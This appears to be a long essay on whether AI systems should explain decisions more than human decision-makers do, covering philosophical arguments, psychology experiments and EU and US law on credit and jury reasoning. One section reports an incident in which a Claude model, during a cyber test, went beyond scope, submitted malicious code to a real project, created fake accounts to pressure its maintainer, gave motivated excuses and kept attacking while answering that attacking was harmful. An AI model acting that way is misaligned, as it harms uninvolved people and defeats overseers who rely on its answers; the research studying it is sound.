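Peters thinks the equal opacity argument fails to account for how giving a reason can change what a person does later. Suppose a recruiter says she rejected an applicant because he lacked relevant experience, when in fact she disliked his manner. Her colleagues will now expect her to care about experience and will call her inconsistent if she hires someone without any, so she has a motive to pay attention to it. Her explanation, though false about the first decision, may become true of later ones. People who attribute a reason to themselves tend to make their later conduct fit it, which philosophers call *mindshaping*.

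Peters finds support in follow-ups to the choice-blindness experiments. When participants saw the same pair of faces again, they chose the face they had given reasons for, not the one they had originally picked. In another study, Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate a political statement, then falsely told some of them that they had rated the opposite claim. Many didn't notice and defended the new position. The change in their opinions could last a week, especially if they had given reasons.

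The usual tools for explaining networks have no such effect. One of the best known, LIME, makes small changes to an input, observes how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that roughly matches the network's behaviour for similar inputs. This gives a *post hoc explanation*, produced after the decision by a separate process that doesn't alter the network. Peters imagines a network that predicts reoffending from ethnicity, in records where ethnicity and age are correlated. If the tool's explanation is that the network relied on age, that explanation will stay wrong until a programmer intervenes. A person who gave the same wrong explanation might start to rely on age as a result.

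This does not help the first applicant. The recruiter disliked his manner, so he may spend a year gaining experience that would not have helped him. People can also commit themselves to bad reasons or, as in the follow-up experiments, to reasons for a choice they never made. Because people are seldom accused of inconsistency, Peters infers that they usually act in line with the reasons they give. But accusations may be rare because few people can compare decisions. A refused borrower never sees the other applicants' files. Most of the magistrates in Dhami's study were somewhat inconsistent when they decided the same case twice.

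Peters claims only that people are sometimes more transparent than AI systems, most plausibly in fields such as medicine and law, where colleagues check one another's reasons. This seems right, and it refutes the view that people are never more transparent, but it doesn't show how often they are.

### Do newer systems act on what they say?

Peters was writing about networks that come with a separate explanation tool. A language model can both make a decision and explain it, and whatever it writes becomes part of the text it uses to produce its next words. If it says that it rejected one applicant for lack of experience, that explanation can influence how it treats the next applicant in the same conversation. So in some AI systems, an explanation can now affect later decisions. The influence normally ends with the conversation, unless someone saves the explanation and supplies it again. A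 recruiter, by contrast, remembers what she said last week, and her colleagues may too.

An incident in July 2026 led to a closer look at whether a model's actions match its answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, though the attack caused no real-world harm.

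Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation with simulated tools. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary so that the model can continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate runs from each edited summary, they asked the model direct questions about the maintainer and the scope of the test, and let it carry on with the task.

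After about four edits on average, the model answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it continued the attack in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 edits. They then added a section to the summary with explicit instructions not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment, including two from OpenAI, frequently attacked in circumstances where they answered that attacking would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models.

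An examiner who questioned Mythos 5 would therefore have got the right answers and learned little about what it was going to do. However, this experiment does not directly test whether models bind themselves by giving reasons. The researchers asked their questions separately, so the answers were not in the text the model was working from when it attacked. The explicit instruction was in that text, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 samples with it, compared with every sample without it. Written statements can evidently influence a model strongly without controlling it reliably. To test Peters' idea more closely, researchers could have a model state its own reason, keep that statement in the text it works from, and count how many later decisions follow it.

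People also do things they would call wrong if asked, and Peters accepts that weakness of will limits how far they live up to their reasons. But a loan officer who has told an examiner that addresses don't matter can expect trouble if she later refuses someone because of an address, while a language model faces no such trouble once the conversation is over. The bank could commit to the model's stated reasons instead, by adopting them as its own policy and checking the model's decisions against them.

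The incident also weakens Zerilli and colleagues' reply to another objection. A bank can discipline an officer but not an algorithm, which might be a reason to demand more explanation from the algorithm. They reply that people need the threat of punishment only because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no bad motives. But a machine may produce convenient excuses without greed or malice. Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid arguments that the maintainer was not a real person. One argument was that the maintainer was an AI system because the project contained a file meant for an AI coding assistant, but plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Every clearly invalid argument the researchers saw favoured the conclusion that allowed the task to continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think that training to complete tasks probably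 caused it, though they say their evidence for the cause is indirect.

### Familiar and unfamiliar opacity

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that AI systems are as transparent as people, but he worries about what the remaining opacity hides. People don't know exactly how a judge arrives at a sentence, but the hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are much the same in everyone. AI systems change quickly, are trained on different data and have different goals. A network might therefore discriminate in a new way that nobody would think to look for. Hill's more extreme example is an AI system that carries out its instructions by turning the universe into paper clips, which no human decision-maker would do. He would apply the same standard to people, and would not entrust decisions to new kinds of human beings whose minds varied as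 much as AI systems do.

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues found the kind of variation Hill has in mind. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, its successor, Mythos 5.1, in 0.3%, and two other models never did. Anyone who expected Mythos 5.1 to behave like Mythos 5 would have been badly wrong. The later Anthropic models may have improved less than these figures suggest, because they more often identified the challenge as a possible test of their conduct. But if a model behaves differently when it identifies a possible test, its opacity is unfamiliar in another way too.

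Hill exaggerates how safe and uniform people are. The history of lending includes plenty of human prejudice, and even among English magistrates, the decisive fact differed from one magistrate to another. His argument also supports closer scrutiny more clearly than it supports explanations. He warns that an AI system could give plausible reasons that disguise what should alarm us, in which case more of those reasons would not help, though tests on strange cases might. He also implies that the extra scrutiny could end. He thinks there might be no relevant difference left between people and opaque AI if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and we had observed it for a long time.

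### Do we understand judges better than algorithms?

Hill's argument relies on people's familiarity with how other people decide. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, tested how much of this familiarity is an illusion. They ran three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. In one, participants considered how either a judge or an algorithm estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. The other two were about job interviews and diagnosing disease from scans.

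Half of the participants immediately rated how well they understood the decision-maker's method, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). The other half first had to explain the method in detail. When people try to explain something, they often discover that they understand it less well than they thought. Psychologists call this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*.

| Decision-maker | Average rating without explaining first | Average rating after explaining |
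|---|---|---|
| Judge | 5.35 | 3.22 |
| Algorithm, risk of reoffending | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Recruiter | 5.92 | 3.74 |
| Algorithm, job interviews | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Radiologist | 4.69 | 2.94 |
| Algorithm, medical scans | 3.17 | 2.61 |

Trying to explain lowered people's rated understanding of the judge by 2.13 points and of the corresponding algorithm by only 0.93. This narrowed the gap between them from 1.39 points to 0.19. For job interviews, however, people who had tried to explain still rated their understanding of the recruiter 0.80 points higher than their understanding of the algorithm.

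Bonezzi and colleagues suspected that people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that a judge does the same. To test this, they told some of another 400 participants that ordinary people find it easy to estimate the risk of reoffending, and told the rest that they find it very hard. Those told it was easy overrated their understanding of the judge by more. Their ratings dropped by 1.38 points after they tried to explain the judge's method, compared with 0.48 for those told it was hard. The message made no significant difference for the algorithm. In a further experiment, participants who first wrote about how they differed from a radiologist overrated their understanding of one by less. Their ratings dropped by 0.36 points, compared with 1.06 for the others.

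Romain Cadario, Chiara Longoni and Carey Morewedge reported a similar pattern for medical decisions in 2021. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, people overrated their understanding of how human doctors decide. Feeling that they understood doctors better than algorithms made them less willing to use the algorithms. A brief explanation of how an algorithm worked made them more willing to use it.

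Both teams measured how well people *felt* they understood. Participants' confidence fell when they tried to explain a judge's method, which suggests that they had been overconfident. But the ratings did not test knowledge, so participants may still have known more about judges than about algorithms. For example, someone who can't explain how a judge weighs the evidence may still be able to predict that an apology will help the defendant.

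### Can a biased demand be right?

Bonezzi and colleagues come close to concluding from these experiments that the demand for explainable AI is a prejudice and that regulators should drop it. In a passage quoted in the British Psychological Society's summary, they say that holding "inscrutable yet more accurate algorithms" to higher standards than people may harm social welfare. As the summary points out, "yet more accurate" is an important qualification, and somebody has to provide clear evidence of that greater accuracy in each field.

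A demand can also be justified even when people make it for a bad reason. A woman who has her boiler inspected because of a frightening dream has no evidence of a fault, but the inspector may still find a gas leak. Many people may want algorithms' decisions explained because they wrongly think they understand judges, but there are reasons to ask more of machines that don't depend on that belief. Engineers can repair a flaw in every copy of a program, and new models can fail in ways that no judge would.

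The experiments undermine one reason for a double standard, the belief that judges can explain less because we already know how they think. Someone who gives up this belief could expect less explanation from algorithms or more from judges. The results give some support to expecting more from judges, because participants' ratings of their own understanding fell for algorithms too. They had apparently overestimated how well they understood both, and a person who realized this would have more reason to want explanations from both.

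### Which versions of the argument survive?

The argument that machines shouldn't have to explain more than people do fails if it relies on people and AI systems being equally opaque. Nobody has shown that they are, and even if they were, they could still differ in how they fail and how easily someone can inspect them.

A narrower version of the argument is sound. It would be unreasonable to ban an AI system only because nobody can give a complete causal account of its decisions, since nobody can give one for human decisions either. The House of Lords committee asked for an explanation that was both "full" and "satisfactory", but an explanation can be satisfactory to a refused applicant without being full if it tells her what counted against her and what she could challenge. Zerilli and colleagues are right that she usually needs reasons, not a description of the network's internals. They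 are less convincing if they mean that nobody else needs such a description, because an engineer tracing a malfunction does.

The principle that the stakes should set the standard also holds, if "standard" means how confident we should be that the decisions are sound. We may need different evidence for people and machines to reach the same confidence. A new loan officer has a mind broadly like her manager's, and he can ask her to talk through a difficult case. A new network lacks that similarity, but the bank can test it on 10,000 old applications before using it on new ones. It would be reasonable to require that test of the network but not of the officer, who could not get through 10,000 files in a year.

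If it is unfair to ask more of machines than of people, regulators could make the rules fairer by asking more of human decision-makers. A bank that tests its network with pairs of files that differ only in the address could test its loan officers the same way, though less precisely. A bank that has tested only its network has no basis for saying its officers are fairer.

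## What must people and machines explain by law?

The oldest legal duties to give reasons apply to people. A judge who convicts a defendant has to explain why, but jurors usually don't, and some countries forbid them to. Newer rules cover automated decisions, though it may be unclear whether they still apply once a bank employee has signed an automated refusal.

### Judges and officials

In January 2004 a court in Liège, Belgium, sentenced Richard Taxquet to twenty years in prison for murdering a politician and attempting to murder the politician's partner. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict. Taxquet complained to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment, *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), compares what judges and jurors must explain to a defendant.

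Professional judges must state the grounds for their decisions clearly. They need not answer every argument in detail, but the defendant must be able to see that they dealt with the essential issues. According to the court, giving reasons shows the parties that the judge has heard them and obliges the judge to rely on objective arguments. The second purpose resembles Peters' point that people who give a reason tend to bind themselves to it. But a judge knows before she decides that she will have to write reasons a higher court can read.

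Officials have a similar duty. In *Transparency Warranties for Algorithmic Decisions in Administrative Procedures*, Iorio (2026) cites Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which requires the administration to give reasons for its decisions. He argues that this duty must hold even when software wholly or partly replaces the official. He reports that Italian courts accept such software because it makes public offices more efficient, but require a human official to adopt the final decision. The official's approval does not remove the duty to give reasons.

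In *A Transparent Decision-Making in the Digital Age*, Ramotti distinguishes two kinds of transparency a citizen may want from a public office. "Fishbowl transparency" lets her see what officials are doing, for instance by reading their documents, while "reasoned transparency" means that officials explain why they acted. Ramotti argues that access to an algorithm's source code is not enough, because people may still not understand how the code led to the decision.

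### What replaces a jury's reasons

The European Court held that jurors need not give reasons, but that the defendant and the public must still be able to understand the verdict. The presiding judge can help by instructing the jurors on the law and the evidence. The UK government told the court that in the British system, the judge sums up the evidence and sets out the chain of reasoning that leads from the jurors' findings of fact to a verdict. The jurors then deliberate in private.

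Judges can also put precise questions to the jury. At the trial of Maurice Papon, a French official accused of complicity in crimes against humanity, the jury answered 768 of them, and the European Court found that their precision made up for the missing reasons. Taxquet's jury answered 32 questions about eight defendants. Only four concerned him, and they were worded the same for every defendant. Each of the two main questions listed several ways of taking part in the crime, from committing it to inciting someone else, but the jury could answer only yes or no. Taxquet therefore could not tell from the "yes" what the jury thought he had done. He also had no ordinary appeal, and the court unanimously found his trial unfair.

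Putting questions to a jury resembles Ashby's way of studying a sealed box. Nobody enters the jury room, but the jury's answers let an observer rule out more explanations of the verdict. Deliberations are kept secret so that jurors can speak frankly, as the Irish government argued.

Some countries have tried to get reasons from juries anyway. After an earlier ruling in Taxquet's favour, Belgium required its courts to state the main reasons for a conviction, which the judges and jurors write together. In Norway, the judges explain the verdict in exceptional cases, without the jurors. Sverre Erik Jebens, one of the European Court's judges, doubted that such statements reflect the jurors' opinion, because the judges who help write them took no part in the deliberations. The Norwegian statements are post hoc explanations, much like those that LIME produces for a network. Solicitors Journal's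 *Judge and jury* reports that the Swiss canton of Geneva began requiring reasoned verdicts from juries in 1992, with little success, and later abolished jury trial.

The European Court requires little explanation of a jury's verdict. In *Lhermitte v. Belgium* (2016), it found no violation, although the jury had given no reasons for holding the defendant criminally responsible. A smaller panel of the court had reached the same result in 2015. According to Lexploria, a legal research service, that panel relied on the questions to the jury and on two documents written after the verdict, the sentencing judgment and a later judgment on appeal. The dissenting judges in 2016 thought that even someone who read everything could not tell why the jury had found her responsible.

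### The cause or the justification?

A duty to give reasons could require a decision-maker to report what led to her decision, or only to offer reasons that support it. Judges mostly have to offer supporting reasons, which are all that an appeal court can check. Magistrates in England and Wales must give reasons when they refuse bail. Some of the magistrates Dhami studied could have met this duty by citing the seriousness of the offence, even if they had based the decision on another fact.

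But a justification would not have been enough for Taxquet. An anonymous informer had told the police that Taxquet was especially insistent that the politician be killed quickly. The trial court said that this information proved nothing by itself. The European Court pointed out that without reasons for the verdict, nobody could find out whether the jury had convicted him because of the informer's story. Even if a judge had later written an excellent justification from the lawful evidence, that story might still have decided the case.

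### Automated decisions and human signatures

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give her view, contest the decision and demand that a human intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

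These rules apply equally to a scoring formula and a deep neural network, but not to a loan officer who reads the file herself and refuses the loan, even if she can say little about why.

A bank might therefore try to avoid the rules by having an officer sign every refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to make their payments and sells the scores to lenders. It argued that only the lenders made decisions. The court disagreed and held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as the National Law Review explains. According to Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, it didn't matter that people at the bank took part, because a low score led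 banks to refuse the loan in almost all cases.

If the court had agreed with SCHUFA, a refused applicant might have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The bank could have replied that a person had made the decision, and SCHUFA could have replied that it had made no decision, even though only SCHUFA knew how the score had been calculated.

So the rules still apply to a refusal signed by an officer if the score nearly always determines the outcome. It is less clear how independent the officer must be for the rules not to apply. A bank could count how often its officers overrule the score. If they do so in a third of cases after reading the files, they are probably making their own decisions. A low count is harder to interpret, because a careful officer will also agree with a score that is usually right.

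### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, identified as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her creditworthiness as too low. Yet the score the agency sent her indicated very good credit, and its only explanation was that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data about her.

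An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the agency owed her more information, but the Vienna authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that she had already had enough. She went to court again, and an expert drew up a list of what the agency should disclose:

- the personal data it had used
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

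To let her check these, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The CJEU reasoned that CK had a right to contest the decision and couldn't exercise that right properly without understanding the reasons for the refusal. The agency therefore had to explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in plain language. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be concise and intelligible enough. The agency also couldn't refuse to explain on the ground that its calculations were complicated.

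The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The bank's network, for example, estimated an applicant's chance of default at 0.83, when the limit was 0.8. An engineer can raise the applicant's income by £3,000, leave everything else alone and run the network again. If the estimate falls to 0.79, the bank can truthfully tell the applicant that she would have got the loan with £3,000 more. The engineer could calculate the necessary income directly from a simple formula, but may have to find it by trial and error with a network. The applicant receives the same kind of answer either way.

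Such an answer can be true and still leave out something important. If a different postcode would also have brought the estimate down to 0.79, the bank could mention the income and omit the postcode. The judgment makes this harder, because the applicant must also be able to understand which of her data the bank used, and that would include the postcode. But she could know that the bank used her postcode without knowing that a different one would have changed the outcome.

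CK's problem was mainly secrecy. The expert assumed that a formula existed and that the agency could write it down. A company that uses a neural network may not know which principles training has produced, and the CJEU did not explain how such a company could describe them. Complexity is no excuse, so the company must find another adequate way to explain the result or risk breaking the law. The CJEU's suggestion about changed data may be one such way, but the court left the national court to judge whether that would be enough.

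### Secrets that only a court may see

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret, and Austrian law as a rule denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business secret. The CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

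The Vienna court had called this kind of legal procedure a "black box". The company hands over the confidential material and a judge examines it, but the person who asked for it may see only part of it or none.

The procedure also lets someone check the explanation. The Vienna court had worried that companies could otherwise give false information, and what CK had received did seem to contradict the refusal. With the formula and her data, an expert could recalculate her score for the court. CK would then be in a stronger position than the subpostmasters were when English courts presumed that Horizon was working. An expert could reproduce a neural network's score just as exactly, but would find it much harder to say whether the company had described the network's principles correctly.

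### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risk, adds a right to an explanation even when a person makes the decision. Under Article 86, someone can ask an organisation to explain a decision about her that it based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then has to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness.

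A bank could explain the system's role without knowing much about its weights. For example, it could say that a network estimates the chance of default and that an officer refuses anyone above 0.8 unless she finds a mistake in the file. Article 86 therefore mainly addresses what Müller calls shallow opacity, where the staff know something that the applicant doesn't. But to explain the main elements of the decision, the bank may have to say what counted against the applicant, and then it faces the same difficulty as under the GDPR.

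Article 86 would probably not cover a hand-written formula, because the Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce its outputs. An applicant refused because of her score on three yes-or-no questions could be just as puzzled as one refused by a neural network, but she would have to rely on other rules for an explanation. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR still largely governs fully automated refusals.

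Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is uncertain whether anyone can use it yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the Act because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and *Article 113*, which sets the Act's timetable, does not postpone it. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide to the amendments, lists eleven changes, none of them to Article 86.

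But Section 1 contains the rule that classifies the uses in Annex III as high-risk. A bank could argue that no system will be high-risk under this rule until December 2027, so nobody has a right to an explanation before then. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that the EU gave companies more time to meet their obligations without taking away her right. Both readings are plausible, and a court may have to decide.

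### Refusing credit in the United States

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that turns down an applicant must send her an *adverse action notice* that gives the specific principal reasons or tells her she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to meet its internal standards or scored too low.

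This duty applies whether a loan officer, a formula or a neural network makes the decision. If an officer decides by her own judgment, the reasons must relate to facts in the file that she reviewed. If the lender uses a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one because it looks odd. For example, under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender must name the age of the applicant's car as a reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan, and it need not explain the connection. The notice must therefore state what caused the refusal but need not justify it, which is almost the reverse of what the law requires of a judge.

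The commentary accepts several methods of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Imagine a lender with a pass mark of 80:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 |
| Payment record | 10 | 29 | 19 |
| Time at address | 12 | 14 | 2 |
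| Age of car | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| Total | 46 | 80 | 34 |

The notice would list her payment record first and the age of her car second. It could also list the other two factors. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant.

A neural network does not award separate points that a lender can compare in this way. Suppose the bank's engineer finds that a higher income alone would lower the estimate from 0.83 to 0.81, that a clean payment record alone would do the same, and that both together would lower it to 0.70. The separate effects add up to 0.04 of the total fall of 0.13, and the remaining 0.09 comes from the combination. An explanation tool has to follow some convention to divide that 0.09 between the two factors, and a different convention could change which factor appears as the principal reason.

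The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that oversees Regulation B, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. The bureau noted that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender that relies on them must be able to confirm that they are accurate. In a 2023 circular, it warned lenders against picking the nearest item from a standard checklist when the real reason was something else.

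The bureau can withdraw guidance of this kind more easily than a regulation. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check that a circular is still in effect before relying on it. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### The same refusal under three rules

The table shows when a refused applicant could demand an explanation if all three rules covered her bank and Article 86 were fully in operation.

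| How the bank reaches the refusal | GDPR | Article 86 | US notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A network decides automatically | Yes | Only where the GDPR gives no such right | Yes |
| A hand-written formula decides automatically | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| An officer signs, but almost always follows the network | Probably, by the reasoning in SCHUFA | Yes, where the GDPR gives no such right | Yes |
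| An officer weighs the network's estimate against other evidence | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| An officer decides without any software | No | No | Yes |

Of the three rules, only the American one gives the applicant a right to reasons in every row, but she can't rely on all of those reasons equally. If the bank used the points table, an inspector can repeat the subtraction and see whether the notice named the right factors. If an officer used her own judgment, the inspector can check that the missed payments are in the file, but has little more than the officer's word that they led to the refusal.

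## What should accountability ask of an opaque decision-maker?

An explanation of a loan refusal can serve one purpose well and be useless for another. The applicant may want to contest the refusal or find out how to get a loan next year. An examiner may be looking for errors and prejudice across thousands of refusals, and a court may need to know who should be held responsible for one of them.

### One refusal, three decision-makers

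A hypothetical applicant earns £32,000 and has lived at the same address for six years. Her file shows two missed payments in the past three years, but one of them belongs to someone else with the same name.

A loan officer who refuses an applicant can tell her that the missed payments on her file worried him. She can show him that one isn't hers, and he can reconsider. He can also answer questions that nobody planned for, such as whether a letter from her employer would help. But his account of his own reasons may be wrong. If he actually refused her because of her accent, she could correct the file and still not get the loan.

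Now suppose the bank uses a points formula with a pass mark of 60. It gives her one point for each £1,000 of income, two for each year at her address, and 30 for her payment record, less 10 for each missed payment in the past three years. Her score is

32 + 12 + (30 − 20) = 54.

Without the false entry she scores 64 and passes. If both missed payments had been hers, she could have worked out that she needed to raise her income by £6,000, stay at the same address for three more years, or wait until one of the missed payments was more than three years old. The formula doesn't show why a missed payment should lower the score by as much as £10,000 of income raises it. To dispute that, she would have to ask the people who set the points, and they may have had evidence or may have guessed.

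Finally, suppose the bank uses its neural network, which puts her chance of default at 0.83, and refuses anyone above 0.8. The engineer removes the false entry and reruns the network, but the estimate only falls to 0.82, so the bank still refuses her. Nobody can tell her what else in her file keeps the estimate so high. The engineer may find, by trying out changes, that another £3,000 of income would bring it down to 0.79. That helps her only if the bank still uses the same network when she reapplies.

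| Purpose | Loan officer | Points formula | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contesting the refusal | Reasons she can dispute, which may not be the real ones | The whole calculation, but no defence of the points | Corrected data and a new estimate, but no reasoning to dispute |
| Changing her conduct | Advice that he may not follow himself next time | Exact targets, while the formula stays in force | Targets found by trial and error, for this version only |
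| Finding errors and bias | His past decisions and a few test files | The formula itself, and figures on who fails it | Thousands of test files, and figures on who fails |
| Assigning responsibility | The officer and his manager | Whoever set the points and the pass mark | Whoever chose the data, the target and the limit, though nobody chose the rule |

An examiner who reads the scoring formula still needs figures on who fails. The formula doesn't mention age, but it gives points for years at an address, so young people who move for work score lower.

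People can sometimes find a network's error without understanding its weights. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, mentions Tesla driving software that took the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed the car on a motorway. Anyone who has seen both can guess the cause, but it is harder to guess why the applicant's estimate stayed at 0.82.

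### A right to a justification

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) argues that people need a right to a justification more than a right to an explanation. A justification gives normative reasons for a decision, whether or not those reasons motivated anyone. The paper's example is Tom, whom an algorithm has placed low in the queue for a kidney. He needs to know whether his place is defensible, given his need, the transplant's chance of success and how long he would probably live afterwards. If the algorithm had put fifty older white patients in poor health ahead of fifty healthy young Black patients, a description of its weights would not make the queue acceptable.

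They also deny that trust depends on understanding. Doctors have prescribed paracetamol for decades without fully knowing how it works. Conversely, nobody should trust an otherwise fair formula for allocating organs that marks down anyone who drives a red sports car, even if the formula is simple enough for everyone to understand.

Babic and colleagues have little hope for tools such as LIME, which fits a weighted sum to a network's behaviour near one case. Suppose that, for applicants like ours, the fitted sum lowers the estimate by 0.01 for each extra £1,000 of income. An extra £3,000 gives 0.82 − 0.03 = 0.79, which is right, but an extra £90,000 gives 0.82 − 0.90 = −0.08, which can't be a probability. The sum describes the network only near this applicant, so another applicant would get a different explanation from the same network.

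*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) also concludes that these tools' outputs are not reasons, because giving someone's reasons assumes that they have recognisable beliefs and concerns. It recommends treating the outputs as causal explanations and warns that people who take them for reasons may rely on them too much. An accurate causal explanation is the right kind for an applicant who wants to change her conduct.

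A justification is a poor guide for a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change. Suppose the bank defends its refusal by pointing to a payment she really did miss. She pays every bill for three years and applies again, but the network refuses her because something else had raised its risk estimate. The bank could prevent this by promising a loan to anyone who deals with the reasons it gave. Those reasons would then be a binding rule, and the network would decide only the cases that the rule didn't cover.

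Bank staff could also write a respectable justification for almost any refusal. Babic and colleagues accept that justifications can be false or merely placate people, but argue that a stated reason at least gives others something to examine. A hospital might treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, then find that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. Its policy may still be sound if the white patients were sicker, but is much harder to defend if the hospital's measure of sickness missed illness in Black patients. This example shows how to test a justification, but it also shows that explanations are still necessary, because the hospital can't tell which is true without finding out how its measure works.

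One proposal is to require justifications for only some decisions. Nobody needs one for each trade a financial algorithm makes, but a patient refused scarce treatment may have a right to one. For decisions in between, the proposal suggests that people could apply for a justification, much as they apply for an appeal.

### Reliability without reasons

Juan Durán's computational reliabilism requires evidence that the algorithm is reliable, not an explanation of the individual decision. *Beyond transparency* sorts this evidence into three kinds: evidence that the algorithm performs well technically, that it is connected with established knowledge, and that it has survived debate and repeated testing by other people.

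Durán illustrates why performance isn't enough with a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. On a set of more than 1,850 identity photographs, the network scored 0.95 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a program separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, it did no better than chance, so it had evidently found some pattern in the original photographs. But who counts as a criminal depends on laws and courts, and nothing known about faces supports inferring criminality from them. Durán therefore considers the network unreliable as a judge of criminality, however well it sorts photographs.

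He adds that an algorithm may be reliable in only one place. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgment.

By this standard, a bank would have to show that its network's inputs are relevant to repaying a loan and that the network works for the bank's own customers. This test is demanding, but it does little to help a person who has been refused. Suppose 95 of every 100 refusals are right. All 100 applicants get the same letter, so the five whom the bank wrongly refused can't tell that it made a mistake in their case.

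Buijsman objects that an accurate system may not lead to accurate decisions, because people usually make the final decision. In one study he cites, participants judging whether hotel reviews were deceptive were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% of the time with advice from a system that was right 86% of the time. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. In another study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 candidates, and those with an assistant that was 85% accurate spent less time on the task and did worse than those whose assistant was 75% accurate.

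It is less clear that explanations would solve this. In most studies, showing people which inputs mattered, or how a different input would have changed the output, made little or no difference to their decisions. Buijsman points out that it didn't help them predict the system's outputs either, so they probably didn't understand the system any better. A few studies did find that people over-relied on the system less when explanations were designed to make its answers easier to check.

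He proposes keeping opaque systems away from the final decision. One system for hospitals suggests which tests would help determine whether a patient has sepsis, and the doctor then makes the diagnosis from the results. At one insurance company, software pays the straightforward claims and passes the others to employees, who decide without its help. A bank could do the same by letting its network approve loans but never refuse them. An officer who had not seen the network's estimate would decide the remaining applications, so each refused applicant could question someone who had read her file and could change his mind.

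This is probably the most practical of the proposals, though it has weaknesses. The officer would soon realize that every file on his desk had failed the screening, and might read them with suspicion. To counter that, the bank could mix in some files that the network had passed. The network would also still determine who got a loan in minutes and who waited weeks, so if it underrated people from one district, they would make up most of those waiting. And the officer's reasons would be open to the usual doubts about self-reports.

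### Someone who can answer for the result

Koskinen thinks reliability also leaves out responsibility. She distinguishes trusting people, who can betray us, from relying on things, which can only disappoint us. Someone who crosses a bridge trusts its engineers, and a scientist using an unfamiliar instrument trusts the people who built and understand it. If nobody fully understands an AI system, nobody can take full and informed responsibility for it. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists test such systems, but says they don't deal with responsibility at all.

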